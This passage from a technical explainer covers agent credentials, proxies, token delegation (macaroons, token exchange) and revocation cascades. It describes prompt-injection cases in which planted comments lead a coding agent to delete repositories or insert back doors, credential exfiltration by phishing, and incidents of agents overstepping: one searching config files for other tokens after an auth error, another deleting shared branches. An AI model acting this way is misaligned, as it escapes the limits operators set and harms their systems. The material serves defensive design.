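SHADI, a host runtime described in AGNTCY's *Architecture*, applies a similar check when it releases a stored secret. An agent can ask SHADI to give a key to a particular tool without receiving the key itself. On macOS and Linux, SHADI's broker verifies the tool's process ID, its executable and a random value created for that launch, and can also check the file's hash. It then hands over the secret once and closes the channel. The coder could start a program that pushes its branch without the key entering the coder's own memory. This works best for tools with one narrow job. A general interpreter such as Python has the same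 path and hash whatever script it runs, so approving it would approve every script the coder can write.

Unlike SPIRE, SHADI calculates each agent's private key from the owner's key material and the agent's name, so anyone holding that material can recompute the key and confirm whose agent it is. But a thief who gets the material can calculate the keys of all the owner's agents. Replacing one agent's key would also mean changing the agent's name or the owner's material, because the same inputs always produce the same key.

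### What a thief gains and what the log shows

Many operators skip issuance and paste one key into every agent's settings. NIST calls this the fastest way to get a demonstration working. It also warns that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. The common choices compare as follows:

| Credential | What a thief gains | When access ends | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
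| One static key for all agents | Everything that any of the agents may do | When somebody replaces the key | One name for all the agents and the thief |
| A static key for each agent | Everything that one agent may do | When somebody replaces the key | The agent's name, for its own actions and the thief's |
| A short-lived token for one agent and task | The operations in the token's scope | At expiry, usually within minutes or hours | The agent's name and the session that received the token |

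With a shared key, the operator also has to interrupt every agent to stop one, and may hesitate to do so.

Some operators let the agent use a person's login instead. The log then attributes the agent's actions to the person, and the agent can reach everything the person can. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out in the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He would give every agent its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the log should show both names.

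Under this scheme, a support agent that sorts every customer's tickets acts under its own name, because it works for the business rather than any one employee. An agent that changes servers for an engineer also carries the engineer's identity. NIST likewise wants agents to have their own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Anthropic has not settled how to identify agents that work across several platforms, but suggests that the answer may combine a separate identity with inherited permissions.

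### Fifteen minutes against ninety days

Expiry limits a theft that nobody notices. Let *L* be a credential's lifetime, *a* its age when the thief copies it, and *d* the time from the theft until somebody revokes it. The thief can use it for

*E* = min(*L* − *a*, *d*)

Compare a token valid for 15 minutes with a key that the operator replaces every 90 days, which is 129,600 minutes:

| Situation | 15-minute token | 90-day key |
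|---|---|---|
| Stolen when new, never noticed | 15 minutes | 90 days |
| Stolen at a random moment, never noticed (average) | 7.5 minutes | 45 days |
| Stolen when new, revoked after 24 hours | 15 minutes | 24 hours |

A stolen key that lasts 90 days exposes the account for 8,640 times as long as one that lasts 15 minutes, if nobody notices the theft. The ratio falls to 96 if somebody revokes the 90-day key after a day. Short lifetimes therefore help most when operators are slow to detect theft. The 90-day figure assumes that the operator disables the old key when issuing the new one.

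Even a fifteen-minute expiry does little to prevent damage that takes seconds. A thief who sends ten requests a second can make 9,000 before the token expires, which may be enough to copy or delete a repository.

The calculation also assumes that the thief copies one token and leaves. A thief who can keep reading the place where new tokens arrive will always have a valid one. So will a thief who finds a refresh token, a credential used to obtain new access tokens. Thakker describes a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token as effectively a long-lived secret. SPIRE needs no refresh token because its local service can check the process again.

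Frequent renewal also makes agents harder to operate. An agent that runs continuously needs 8,640 tokens in 90 days, and every agent that depends on the issuer stops if the issuer is unavailable for more than 15 minutes.

### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a holder

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If the coder's token appears in a log file, anyone who can read the log can use the token until it expires.

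A holder-bound token contains the fingerprint of a public key, and the service accepts the token only from a caller that proves it has the matching private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has standardized two ways to do this.

The first uses mutual TLS. Only the server presents a certificate in an ordinary encrypted web connection, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves during the connection's setup that it holds the private key. The issuer puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token, and the service refuses the token if the hash doesn't match the certificate on the connection. A SPIRE certificate can be used for this, but every proxy on the route has to preserve the client's certificate or pass on its details reliably.

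The second, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), works inside the request instead of the connection:

1. The coder generates a key pair and proves to the issuer that it holds the private key.
2. The issuer puts the public key's fingerprint in the token.
3. For each request, the coder signs a small proof containing the operation (such as "read" or "post"), the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
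4. The service verifies the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and checks that the proof is recent and matches this request.

A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature in step 3. A thief who also copies a proof can reuse it only for requests to the same address, and only while the proof is fresh. Those requests could carry different content, because the proof does not cover the request body. The service can prevent reuse by remembering each proof's unique number and rejecting repeats.

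Neither method helps if the private key is in the same folder as the token, because the thief will copy both. The key has to stay in hardware, or in a process that signs on request without revealing it. Binding also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked coder can make correctly signed requests itself.

### Three places to keep a secret

The simplest place to keep a key is somewhere the agent can read, such as an environment variable or a file in the home directory. Any text that influences the agent may then be able to make it disclose the key. In an internal phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude Code disclosed an employee's local cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, namely file restrictions that put the credentials out of reach and network restrictions that block the upload. All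 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that a model can fail almost every time against one well-made request, but not how often other attempts would succeed.

An operating-system keystore, such as Keychain on macOS, encrypts secrets on disk and releases them to authorized programs. This protects the secrets from somebody who copies the disk, but less so from an agent running under the user's own account, because some keystores, once unlocked, release secrets to any program that user runs. Claude Cowork strengthens the protection by keeping the user's credentials in the host's keychain and running the agent's code in a virtual machine that cannot access it.

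AGNTCY suggests deciding what a process may do with a secret, not just whether it may have it. A process could be allowed to read the value, to have it passed to a specified child process, or to request an operation, such as a signature, that another component performs with it. Programs driven by a language model should seldom be allowed to read the value. SHADI still supports putting secrets in environment variables for compatibility, but its documentation classifies this as deliberate disclosure.

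The third place to keep keys is a proxy outside the sandbox. The coder sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding the request. Thakker recommends that the proxy first verify the agent's identity and then obtain a short-lived credential for that one call. For services that accept only static keys, he considers a proxy the only way to keep the key from the agent. The proxy has to be properly separate from the agent, because, as Thakker points out, putting a vault on the agent's own machine moves the secret without protecting it.

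| Place | Can a hijacked agent copy the secret? | Can it misuse the access while running? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Operating-system keystore | Yes, if the keystore answers the agent's account | Yes, if the keystore or another program acts for the agent |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | No, if the proxy is isolated and services do not return the key | Yes, for any request the proxy permits |

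In hyperhive, by contrast, agents can read their own tokens. Its developers rely on narrow scope instead, as the last column shows. Each token works only for one agent's account on the code host or the chat server. Other agents can look up an agent's chat name but cannot read its token.

On the internal code host, these limits hold even if the token leaks. Agents cannot create repositories. Only the operators' team can merge into existing ones, and only after a member of that team approves. An agent's account cannot change those settings. Someone who stole the coder's token could push unwanted branches and post comments under the coder's name, but could not merge anything into the protected branch.

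This argument is sound for damage during a session, because it hardly matters whether the agent or a proxy attached the key to a harmful request. But someone could copy a readable bearer token out of the container and use it from another machine, even after the operator has stopped the agent. hyperhive's security model specifies no expiry to prevent this. Its approach suits services where the operator can give a key narrow rights, such as hyperhive's own code host, but is a poor fit for a cloud provider's master key.

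### How a proxy becomes a confused deputy

Suppose the proxy in the running example holds a key with full rights over the code host. A stranger's comment leads the coder to request deletion of a repository. The coder has no key that permits this, but the request goes to an approved host, so the proxy attaches its own key and forwards it. The proxy has then used its authority on behalf of someone who lacked it, as Hardy's compiler did.

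To prevent this, the proxy has to identify the calling agent and check the operation as well as the destination. If it identifies the coder by user ID or SPIRE certificate, it can permit a push to `task-12` and refuse everything else. It should also use a different credential for each agent. Thakker warns against passing the caller's token on to further services, because each one becomes another place where it could be stolen.

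In Claude Cowork, checking only a request's destination failed in a different way. After an outside report, Anthropic found that files could leave a user's workspace through Anthropic's own API, which the network rules had to allow, using an API key from someone else's account. No one had stolen the user's credentials. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token and blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

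Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine could probably interfere with the proxy more easily there than on the host.

Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available there. It also observes that in its incidents the standard isolation software worked, while the custom proxy failed. Many credential proxies are also custom programs, so operators should test them as carefully as the secrets they protect warrant.

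### Identity standards at the end of 2026

An operator can already build most of this from finished standards, though no finished standard covers agents specifically. The IETF published the mutual TLS method in 2020 and DPoP in 2023, both as additions to OAuth 2.0, the usual system for giving one program limited access to an account on another. Conventional server software has used SPIFFE for years.

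NIST's work is at the stage of principles and consultation. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which it asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists OAuth and SPIFFE/SPIRE among the candidates.

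In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). They call for every agent to have a distinct identity that leads back to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a log that the agent cannot alter, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not yet satisfy all ten. It plans a practice guide with working examples. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026.)

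Guidance on tokens in general is further along. NIST took comments until January 2026 on a draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). On 15 September 2026, it announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026).

The newer IETF standards are unfinished. In August, NIST described WIMSE, which covers workload identity across several systems, as an emerging standard. It said the same of a method for using an identity from one organization's login system to get access to another service. Transaction Tokens, another proposal, would carry the limits on a request along a chain of agents. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST considers that work early-stage.

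The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools, has the most detailed rules in use. Its authorization specification, dated 28 July 2026, follows a draft of OAuth 2.1. A separate authorization server issues access tokens to the agent's software, which acts as the client, and the tool server accepts them. According to *What is MCP authorization?* by WorkOS, a company that sells login services, these tokens are short-lived and each works on only one tool server.

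The July version of the Model Context Protocol also protects the credentials a client uses to identify itself. The client must store these credentials separately for each authorization server and never send one server's credentials to another. When a response identifies the authorization server that sent it, the client must also verify that identity, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. These rules make it harder for a hostile server to collect credentials meant for another server.

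Rules help only where developers apply them. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional and told local tool servers to take credentials from their environment, which the agent can often read. In May 2026, researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, and 3,233 of them (about 41%) offered their tools without authentication. They also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one fault in each, as Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* reports. Some of the open servers may offer only public information, and the survey predates the July 2026 version of the protocol. The most common faults involved the automatic registration of unknown clients, which that version has begun to phase out.

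Even when implemented correctly, OAuth identifies the user and the client software, not a particular agent within it. If the coder and reviewer agents reach a tool server through the same registered client, they appear to the server as one client acting for one user. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026), MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, list agent identity among the priorities for coming versions.

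## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

A token issuer can limit the coder to one branch if it can identify the coder's task. In a larger project, another agent may assign that task. Suppose the operator in the running example adds a coordinator, an agent that divides a job into tasks and starts a coder for each one. The coordinator has a credential for the code host, and every coder needs one too.

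### Three credentials a sub-agent could use

| Coder's credential | What a hijacked coder could do | What the code host's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's own credential | Everything the coordinator may do | The coordinator's name for every action |
| A standing credential that belongs to the coder | Everything that any coding task might need | The coder's name, but not who asked |
| A derived credential for one task | What that credential permits, until it expires | The coder's name and, if the token records it, the coordinator's |

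Sharing the coordinator's credential takes the least work, and it has the same effect as the inherited permissions Li and colleagues found in coding agents.

A standing credential improves the log but can turn the sub-agent into a confused deputy. In the invoice attack, the user had authorized the orchestrator only to read, but the finance sub-agent had its own payment credential and paid when the orchestrator asked. The attack would have failed if the sub-agent could pay only with a credential derived from the orchestrator's, because nobody can derive a right to pay from a right to read. This applies Hardy's remedy to agents, since the deputy acts only with the authority that comes with the request.

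The protection disappears if the sub-agent also keeps a standing credential for the same tool, because a misled model can then use whichever credential works.

### The delegated right must be a subset

Let *R(x)* be the set of requests that party *x* may make. Safe delegation requires:

*R*(coder) ⊆ *R*(coordinator) ⊆ *R*(operator)

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) applies this rule to every step of a chain and adds a maximum length, which the first token sets. In the running example, the chain could look like this:

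| Holder | Operations | Branches | Valid until | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Push, merge, revert | All | No limit | Two steps |
| Coordinator | Push | `task-10` to `task-19` | 18:00 | One step |
| Coder | Push | `task-12` | 10:15 | None |

The coder can push to `task-12` at 10:05, because all three rows permit it. It cannot push to `task-13`, although the coordinator can. The coordinator cannot give the coder the right to merge or a token that lasts until 20:00, because the coordinator has neither.

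*AgentCap* (2026) treats a request for wider rights as malformed, so no policy setting can approve it. It also requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types before one may delegate to the other. For example, an operator could write a rule that lets coordinators delegate to coders, but no rule that lets reviewers delegate their right to approve.

The subset rule limits what an agent can delegate but does not require it to delegate less than it has. The coordinator may give the coder access to all ten branches, since a set is a subset of itself. If the coordinator's model chooses the scope, text that misleads the model can widen the coder's access to as many as all ten branches. A program could instead choose the scope by looking up the branch for task 12 in the task list.

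For quantities, the delegated limits must also add up to no more than the parent's limit. If the coordinator may spend $100 and gives each of five coders a $100 limit, no coder's limit exceeds the coordinator's, but together the coders can spend $500. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) includes an aggregate allocation of this kind for a whole population of agents.

### How macaroons let a holder narrow a token

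A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it for cloud services, where one service often needs to give a second service limited access to a third.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but someone without the key cannot feasibly produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

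In the running example, the code host has a secret root key *K*. The chain then works like this:

1. The host picks a random identifier *n*, calculates *s₀* = HMAC(*K*, *n*), and gives *n* and *s₀* to the operator.
2. The operator writes a restriction *c₁*, "push to `task-10` through `task-19` before 18:00", and calculates *s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, *c₁*). The coordinator receives *n*, *c₁* and *s₁*.
3. The coordinator writes *c₂*, "only `task-12`, before 10:15", and calculates *s₂* = HMAC(*s₁*, *c₂*). The coder receives *n*, *c₁*, *c₂* and *s₂*.
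4. The coder sends these four values with its push.
5. The host starts from *K*, recalculates *s₀*, *s₁* and *s₂*, and compares the result with the signature it received. It then checks that the push satisfies both restrictions.

Each signature is the key for the next one. To remove *c₂*, the coder would need *s₁*, which it never received and cannot calculate from *s₂*. Because it has *s₂*, it can still add a restriction *c₃* for a helper of its own.

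Adding a restriction can never widen the token. Let *P(c)* be the set of requests that satisfy restriction *c*. The host permits only requests that satisfy every restriction, and:

*P(c₁)* ∩ *P(c₂)* ∩ *P(c₃)* ⊆ *P(c₁)* ∩ *P(c₂)*

If the coordinator wrote "only `main`" as its restriction, no request could satisfy both *c₁* and *c₂*, and the coder would have a useless but harmless token. The host therefore never has to decide whether one scope fits inside another. Software that does compare scopes can get this wrong, for example by overlooking that a rule for names that begin with `task-1` also covers `task-100`.

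The calculations are fast. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC and 458 microseconds for an RSA signature, a common kind of public-key signature.

The main drawback is that only the issuing service can verify a macaroon. Verification requires the root key, which the service can't safely share because anyone who has it can create unrestricted tokens. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that avoids this but takes more computation. Macaroons are also bearer tokens unless someone adds a restriction that ties them to a holder. The signature chain only stops a holder from removing restrictions, so if the coordinator leaves its own broader token in a folder the coder can read, the coder can use that token instead.

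### How token exchange differs

OAuth Token Exchange instead has a central server create every new token. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the original user, so the code host cannot tell the coder from the operator. With delegation, the token also identifies the party acting for the user.

A delegation to the coder could work like this:

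1. The coordinator sends the authorization server its own token, which shows that it acts for the operator, and a second token that identifies the coder.
2. It requests a new token for pushing to `task-12`.
3. The server authenticates the coordinator, validates both tokens and applies its policy. The first token may itself list who is allowed to act for the operator.
4. The server issues a token with the operator as its subject, the coder as the current actor and the coordinator as an earlier actor.
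5. The coordinator passes the new token to the coder and keeps its own.

| Question | Macaroon | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the coder's token? | The coordinator | The authorization server |
| What stops the coordinator from widening it? | The chain of signatures | The server's policy |
| Who can verify it? | The service with the root key | Any service that has the issuer's public key, if the issuer signs tokens that way |
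| Can agents delegate while the issuer is offline? | Yes | No |
| Does the token name the agents in the chain? | Only if someone adds their names | Yes, if the server records them |

The subset rule is optional in token exchange. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of delegated tokens to reduce abuse, but they leave the trust model to each deployment. A server could follow the protocol and still issue the coder a broader token than the coordinator's, so an operator who relies on token exchange has to check the server's policy.

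A service must also treat the list of earlier actors as information only, and base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. If the operator learns that an attacker controls the coordinator, the code host cannot use the coordinator's name in the list to refuse the coder's token. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange, or someone has to revoke the token.

Servers may record the delegation chain differently. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

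### Eight requirements and a test broker

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, combine several of these mechanisms. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still be kept within its delegated rights. Their design has a broker that exchanges tokens at each delegation and adds restrictions as a macaroon does. They derive eight requirements, shown here with their assessment of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules:

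| Requirement | MCP specification | How the test broker meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Every right traces back to a person's grant | Partial | The chain starts from the user's login |
| Delegation can only narrow a right | No | Each exchange can only add restrictions |
| A token works only for its intended holder | Partial | Each token names the receiving agent's workload identity |
| Credentials are short-lived | Yes | Every exchange sets a short lifetime |
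| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial | The design uses identities in the style of SPIFFE |
| Revocation reaches enforcement points promptly | Partial | Revoking a token invalidates those derived from it |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | The broker logs the delegation chain for each call |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partial | The broker checks every tool call without a model |

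Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three popular frameworks for building agents. They ran a LangGraph workflow with a script in place of the model and observed whether tool calls outside the task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. By default, none of the three met any of the eight requirements. All three leave authorization to the developer, and none is presented as an authorization system.

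The paper assesses MCP using the specification of 28 July 2026. It finds that MCP's single-server tokens partly protect against theft, but that nothing narrows a right when one agent delegates to another. This assessment is a matter of judgement, and the paper is not fully consistent. A second table comparing nine standards marks MCP as lacking key rotation and revocation and as partly providing an audit log, which contradicts the first table on all three points.

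Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit that gives some support to the finding about LangGraph. In it, Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain and LangGraph do not, by default, check each tool call's actual arguments against the caller's rights.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is about 160 lines of Python. Before each tool call, it checks the token's signature, whether the token has been revoked, whether the caller is the intended holder, and whether the call satisfies every restriction. It withstood 11 attacks they wrote, including attempts to strip a restriction, delegate somebody else's token and use a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens they generated. The 11 targeted attacks are better evidence, because the design uses HMAC codes, which are practically impossible to guess at random.

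In a simulation of 2,000 delegations, a compromised sub-agent with a shared token could reach all 8,100 possible actions every time, where each action is a combination of a tool and a resource. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in its task, which averaged 1.5 because the simulated tasks were small. A coding agent that needs write access to a whole repository could do far more damage. More generally, with the broker, the damage depends on the size of the delegated task and does not grow as the operator adds tools.

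Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. That is too short to include a network round trip, which a broker on another machine would add.

These results need independent replication. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker. They also built the comparison system, which gives one broad token to every agent and lets the model decide how to use it. That system meets none of the eight requirements by design, so its failure against every attack was predictable. The tests used no live model and did not connect the broker to any of the frameworks.

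### Misuse within the delegated scope

Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy attack as one in which "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended". The broker checks only whether the token permits an action, so it cannot block every such attack. They nevertheless report that it blocks all four kinds of attack they consider, including this one.

Suppose the coder has a token for pushing to `task-12`, and a stranger's comment persuades it to add a back door to its code. If the coder pushes to that branch with the valid token before 10:15, the broker allows it, because the same push would be legitimate if the code were sound. If the comment instead told the coder to push to `main`, the broker would refuse. Attenuation stops a confused deputy only when the misuse exceeds the delegated right.

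A broadly scoped task gives an agent more room to misuse its permissions. The email permission that Shi and colleagues describe lets an agent summarize notes, but also extract password-reset links. An operator could exclude most reset links by limiting the permission to messages from one sender about one meeting, but someone would have to know in advance which messages the task needs. Ding and colleagues raise a similar problem with stored state. Poisoned memory can lead an agent to choose a permitted tool that is wrong for the situation, and limits on a credential do not prevent this.

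### Why workload identity matters

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker ties each token to the agent that should use it. In one test, they let the attacker present the victim's identity certificate along with a stolen token, and the broker accepted it. They list this as an assumption of the design. The protection against token theft is therefore only as strong as the attestation that issues those certificates.

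If the coordinator and the coder run the same program under one user ID, attestation cannot distinguish them, so either can use a token meant for the other. If the coder runs inside the coordinator's process, it may also be able to read the coordinator's broader token from memory. Attenuating the coder's token achieves little in that case, because the coder can use the coordinator's instead. Derived credentials limit a sub-agent only if the operator gives it a separate identity and keeps the parent's credentials out of its reach.

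### Revoking a whole chain

If the operator withdraws the coordinator's rights, the token the coordinator gave the coder should stop working too. Otherwise an attacker who controls the coordinator could create a token for a helper in advance and keep acting through that helper after the withdrawal.

One approach is to check the whole chain at every request. In AgentCap, the verifier works back from the coder's token to the first one, checking the signature, the narrowing and the revocation status at each step. It accepts the request only if every step is valid. It never reuses earlier results, so a chain with three delegations needs three revocation checks per request.

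Another approach is to record which tokens came from which and revoke them together. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets store, normally revokes a token's children along with it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) cites Vault as a working example, but notes that it also has orphan tokens, which have no parent. An operator who revokes a chain in Vault could miss an orphan created by an agent in that chain. *xChk* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in production. When someone deletes an agent, the system finds all its descendants and revokes them and their keys.

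Holders of a macaroon can create descendants without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know which ones exist. But every token in the family starts from the same identifier. If the host stores the root key in a database under that identifier, deleting the entry invalidates the whole family. To cancel only the coordinator's part, the operator would have to include a separate delegation number in *c₁*, which the host could then check against a list.

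Token exchange has no built-in link of this kind, so the new token does not depend on the old one after the exchange. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass on revocations, which a server can do by keeping its own record of the tokens it issued.

### What revocation costs online and offline

A verifier that cannot reach the issuer has to rely on whatever it last received. The ways to cut off a revoked token have different costs:

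| Method | How long a revoked token can still work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer at every request | Almost no time | A network trip for each request, and work stops if the issuer is down |
| Download a revocation list at intervals | Until the next successful download | The list must cover every parent token as well |
| Wait for expiry | The rest of the token's lifetime | Agents must renew tokens often |
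| Require regular signals from the parent | Until the allowed gap between signals runs out | Sub-agents also stop if the parent crashes or loses its connection |
| Limit the number of uses | Until the uses run out | Someone must keep a reliable count |

A revocation list adds a delay to the earlier formula for a stolen credential. If the verifier downloads the list every *r* minutes, the thief can use the token for up to

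*E* = min(*L* − *a*, *d* + *r*)

where *L* is the token's lifetime, *a* its age at the theft and *d* the time until somebody revokes it. With a new 15-minute token, a revocation after two minutes and a list every five, the thief has at most seven minutes. If the verifier loses its connection, *r* keeps growing and only expiry ends the access.

Macaroons offer a compromise by letting a restriction require a fresh proof from a separate service, such as confirmation that task 12 is still open. The coder obtains the proof and sends it with the macaroon, so the code host doesn't have to contact that service. Birgisson and colleagues note that one short-lived proof can cover hundreds of macaroons that share the same revocation check. The coder still needs a connection to get a new proof when the old one expires.

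Making authority depend on regular signals from the parent suits sub-agents that should not outlive it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes an existing scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its descendants lose their authority within a limited period, as long as the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys hold. In the running example, stopping the coordinator would eventually stop every coder, even if nobody had a list of them.

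Ding and colleagues report a proposal that limits how many unauthorized operations an agent can perform after a revocation, instead of how long it can keep performing them, so the damage does not depend on the agent's speed. A token that allows 20 requests is exhausted after 20, whether they take a second or an hour. If two offline services accept the same token, the 20 requests would have to be divided between them, or the agent could make 20 requests to each.

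### Agents with more than one parent

Cancelling every descendant works for a simple tree, but it can stop agents that are still needed when two coordinators share one. Suppose coordinators A and B both use tester C, which starts a helper D. If the operator withdraws only A's delegation to C, cancelling C and its descendants would stop both C and D, although B still needs them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. Let *G* be the graph of delegations, *e* the delegation that someone withdraws, and reach(*G*) the agents connected to a trusted starting point. The agents that lose access are:

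*T(e, G)* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The backslash means "except". After the operator withdraws A's delegation, C and D are still reachable through B, so *T* is empty and both keep working. If the operator also withdraws B's delegation, both lose access. Software has to calculate the two withdrawals together, because calculating them separately gives two empty sets, and combining those would leave C and D active.

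Cascades can also stop too soon. If D belongs to another organization, a cascade that covers only the first organization's records will revoke C but not D.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on 500 LangGraph runs, covering 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. The rule preserved access in 320 cases where a simple cascade would have wrongly removed it, but because the runs were repeated, these cases represent far fewer distinct situations. A service can check the result from signed records without contacting a central authority, but only for revocations it has already received. Liu and colleagues rely on other software to deliver those records. They also assume that one valid parent is enough, so the rule does not suit a policy that requires several parents to agree.

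Separate tokens for each task avoid part of this problem. If C has one token from A and another from B, the operator can revoke the first and everything derived from it, while C continues B's work with the second. The problem mainly affects systems that revoke agents instead of tokens. xChk appears to be one, because it records a single parent for each agent and uses that record to find descendants.

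### Work already under way and partial revocation

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a complete cascade might not stop a message, a reservation or a prepared change that an agent has already passed to another system. For example, the coder might have asked the broker to merge a proposal once the tests finish. If the broker checked the token only when it received the request, the merge would go ahead even if the token had since been revoked. The broker should check the token again immediately before it merges.

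The operator may also want to suspend some rights before deciding whether to revoke them. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most that an agent's delegation could allow from what the agent may currently do. If the coordinator has read a suspicious page, the runtime could restrict the coordinator's coders to read-only access while the operator investigates, leaving their credentials valid.

Restoring an agent from a backup can undo a restriction as well. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that restarts from a saved state may repeat requests and regain authority it had already used up. The record of used and revoked tokens therefore has to be stored outside the state that a restart restores.

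Ding and colleagues conclude in their June 2026 survey that partial revocation and revocation cascades "remain largely unaddressed". Only 72 of the 435 works they classified dealt with authority. VERA and several other proposals above appeared later and address parts of the cascade problem.

Partial revocation is still awkward in these designs. Suppose the operator wants to remove `task-12` from the coordinator's ten branches and leave the other nine. AgentCap checks a derived token against a copy of the parent's limits made at delegation, so narrowing the coordinator's rights later would apparently not affect a token the coder already has. With macaroons, the operator can revoke the coordinator's token and issue a narrower one, but this also stops the other nine coders until each receives a new token.

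## When should a change need a second credential?

A narrow token cannot stop the coder in the running example from adding a back door to its own branch. The broker can keep such code from reaching anyone else by refusing to publish it until someone presents a second credential that the coder does not hold. A person usually has to act each time, so operators should reserve this requirement for a few kinds of change.

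### Changes that justify the wait

| Kind of change | Examples | Why the agent's own credential is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It is irreversible | Deleting a repository, paying an invoice, sending private files outside | Nobody can repair the damage after noticing it |
| It alters the rules | Editing the configuration file, creating an agent, switching off a log | The agent could give itself further rights or hide what it does |
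| It releases an agent's work to others | Merging into the main branch, deploying to production | People and other agents start to rely on the work |

A merge can be dangerous even though the operator can revert it in seconds, because a deployment may have run the code, or other agents may have built on it, before the revert.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists what the classifier blocks by default. The list is similar to the table and includes mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to the agent's own permissions, direct pushes to the main branch and production deployments.

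These changes are risky even without an attacker. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

hyperhive requires the operator's approval when an agent wants to change a configuration, create another agent, update shared software dependencies or schedule a message for later, according to hyperhive's *Approvals + helper events*. An agent can still set a simple reminder for itself without asking. In the running example, the coder likewise needs no approval to update its task's status or push a draft, because the operator can easily correct either one.

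### Five forms

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administrator token | The operator keeps a token with wider rights and uses it only for sensitive changes | Anyone who copies the token can use it |
| Renewed authentication | The service makes the operator log in again just before the change | The new login may stay valid for other changes |
| Hardware key | A small device holds a private key and signs only after someone touches it | Most such devices have no screen to show what the touch authorizes |
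| Approver's signature | Another person signs a description of the change | The approver may sign without reading |
| Quorum | A set number of named signers must approve | One attack or one misleading text may affect several signers |

Renewed authentication can remain valid for later commands. The Linux command `sudo`, for example, requires a password before it runs something as root, then usually doesn't require it again for several minutes. During that time, an agent that runs commands in the same terminal may be able to run a command as root that the operator never saw.

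A hardware key's private key can't be copied, because it never leaves the device. But touching the device shows only that somebody was present. In an ordinary web login, the key signs a random challenge from the service, so the service has to connect that signature to a particular change.

A permission prompt in the agent's own window is weaker than these five forms. The user has already logged in, so a click adds no evidence of who is approving.

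### Conditions for real protection

**The agent cannot reach the credential.** In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Such a search would find an administrator token in the operator's home directory. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the cloud version of Claude Code keeps signing keys and the user's Git credentials outside the agent's sandbox. The agent gets only a narrow credential for a proxy, which attaches the real token.

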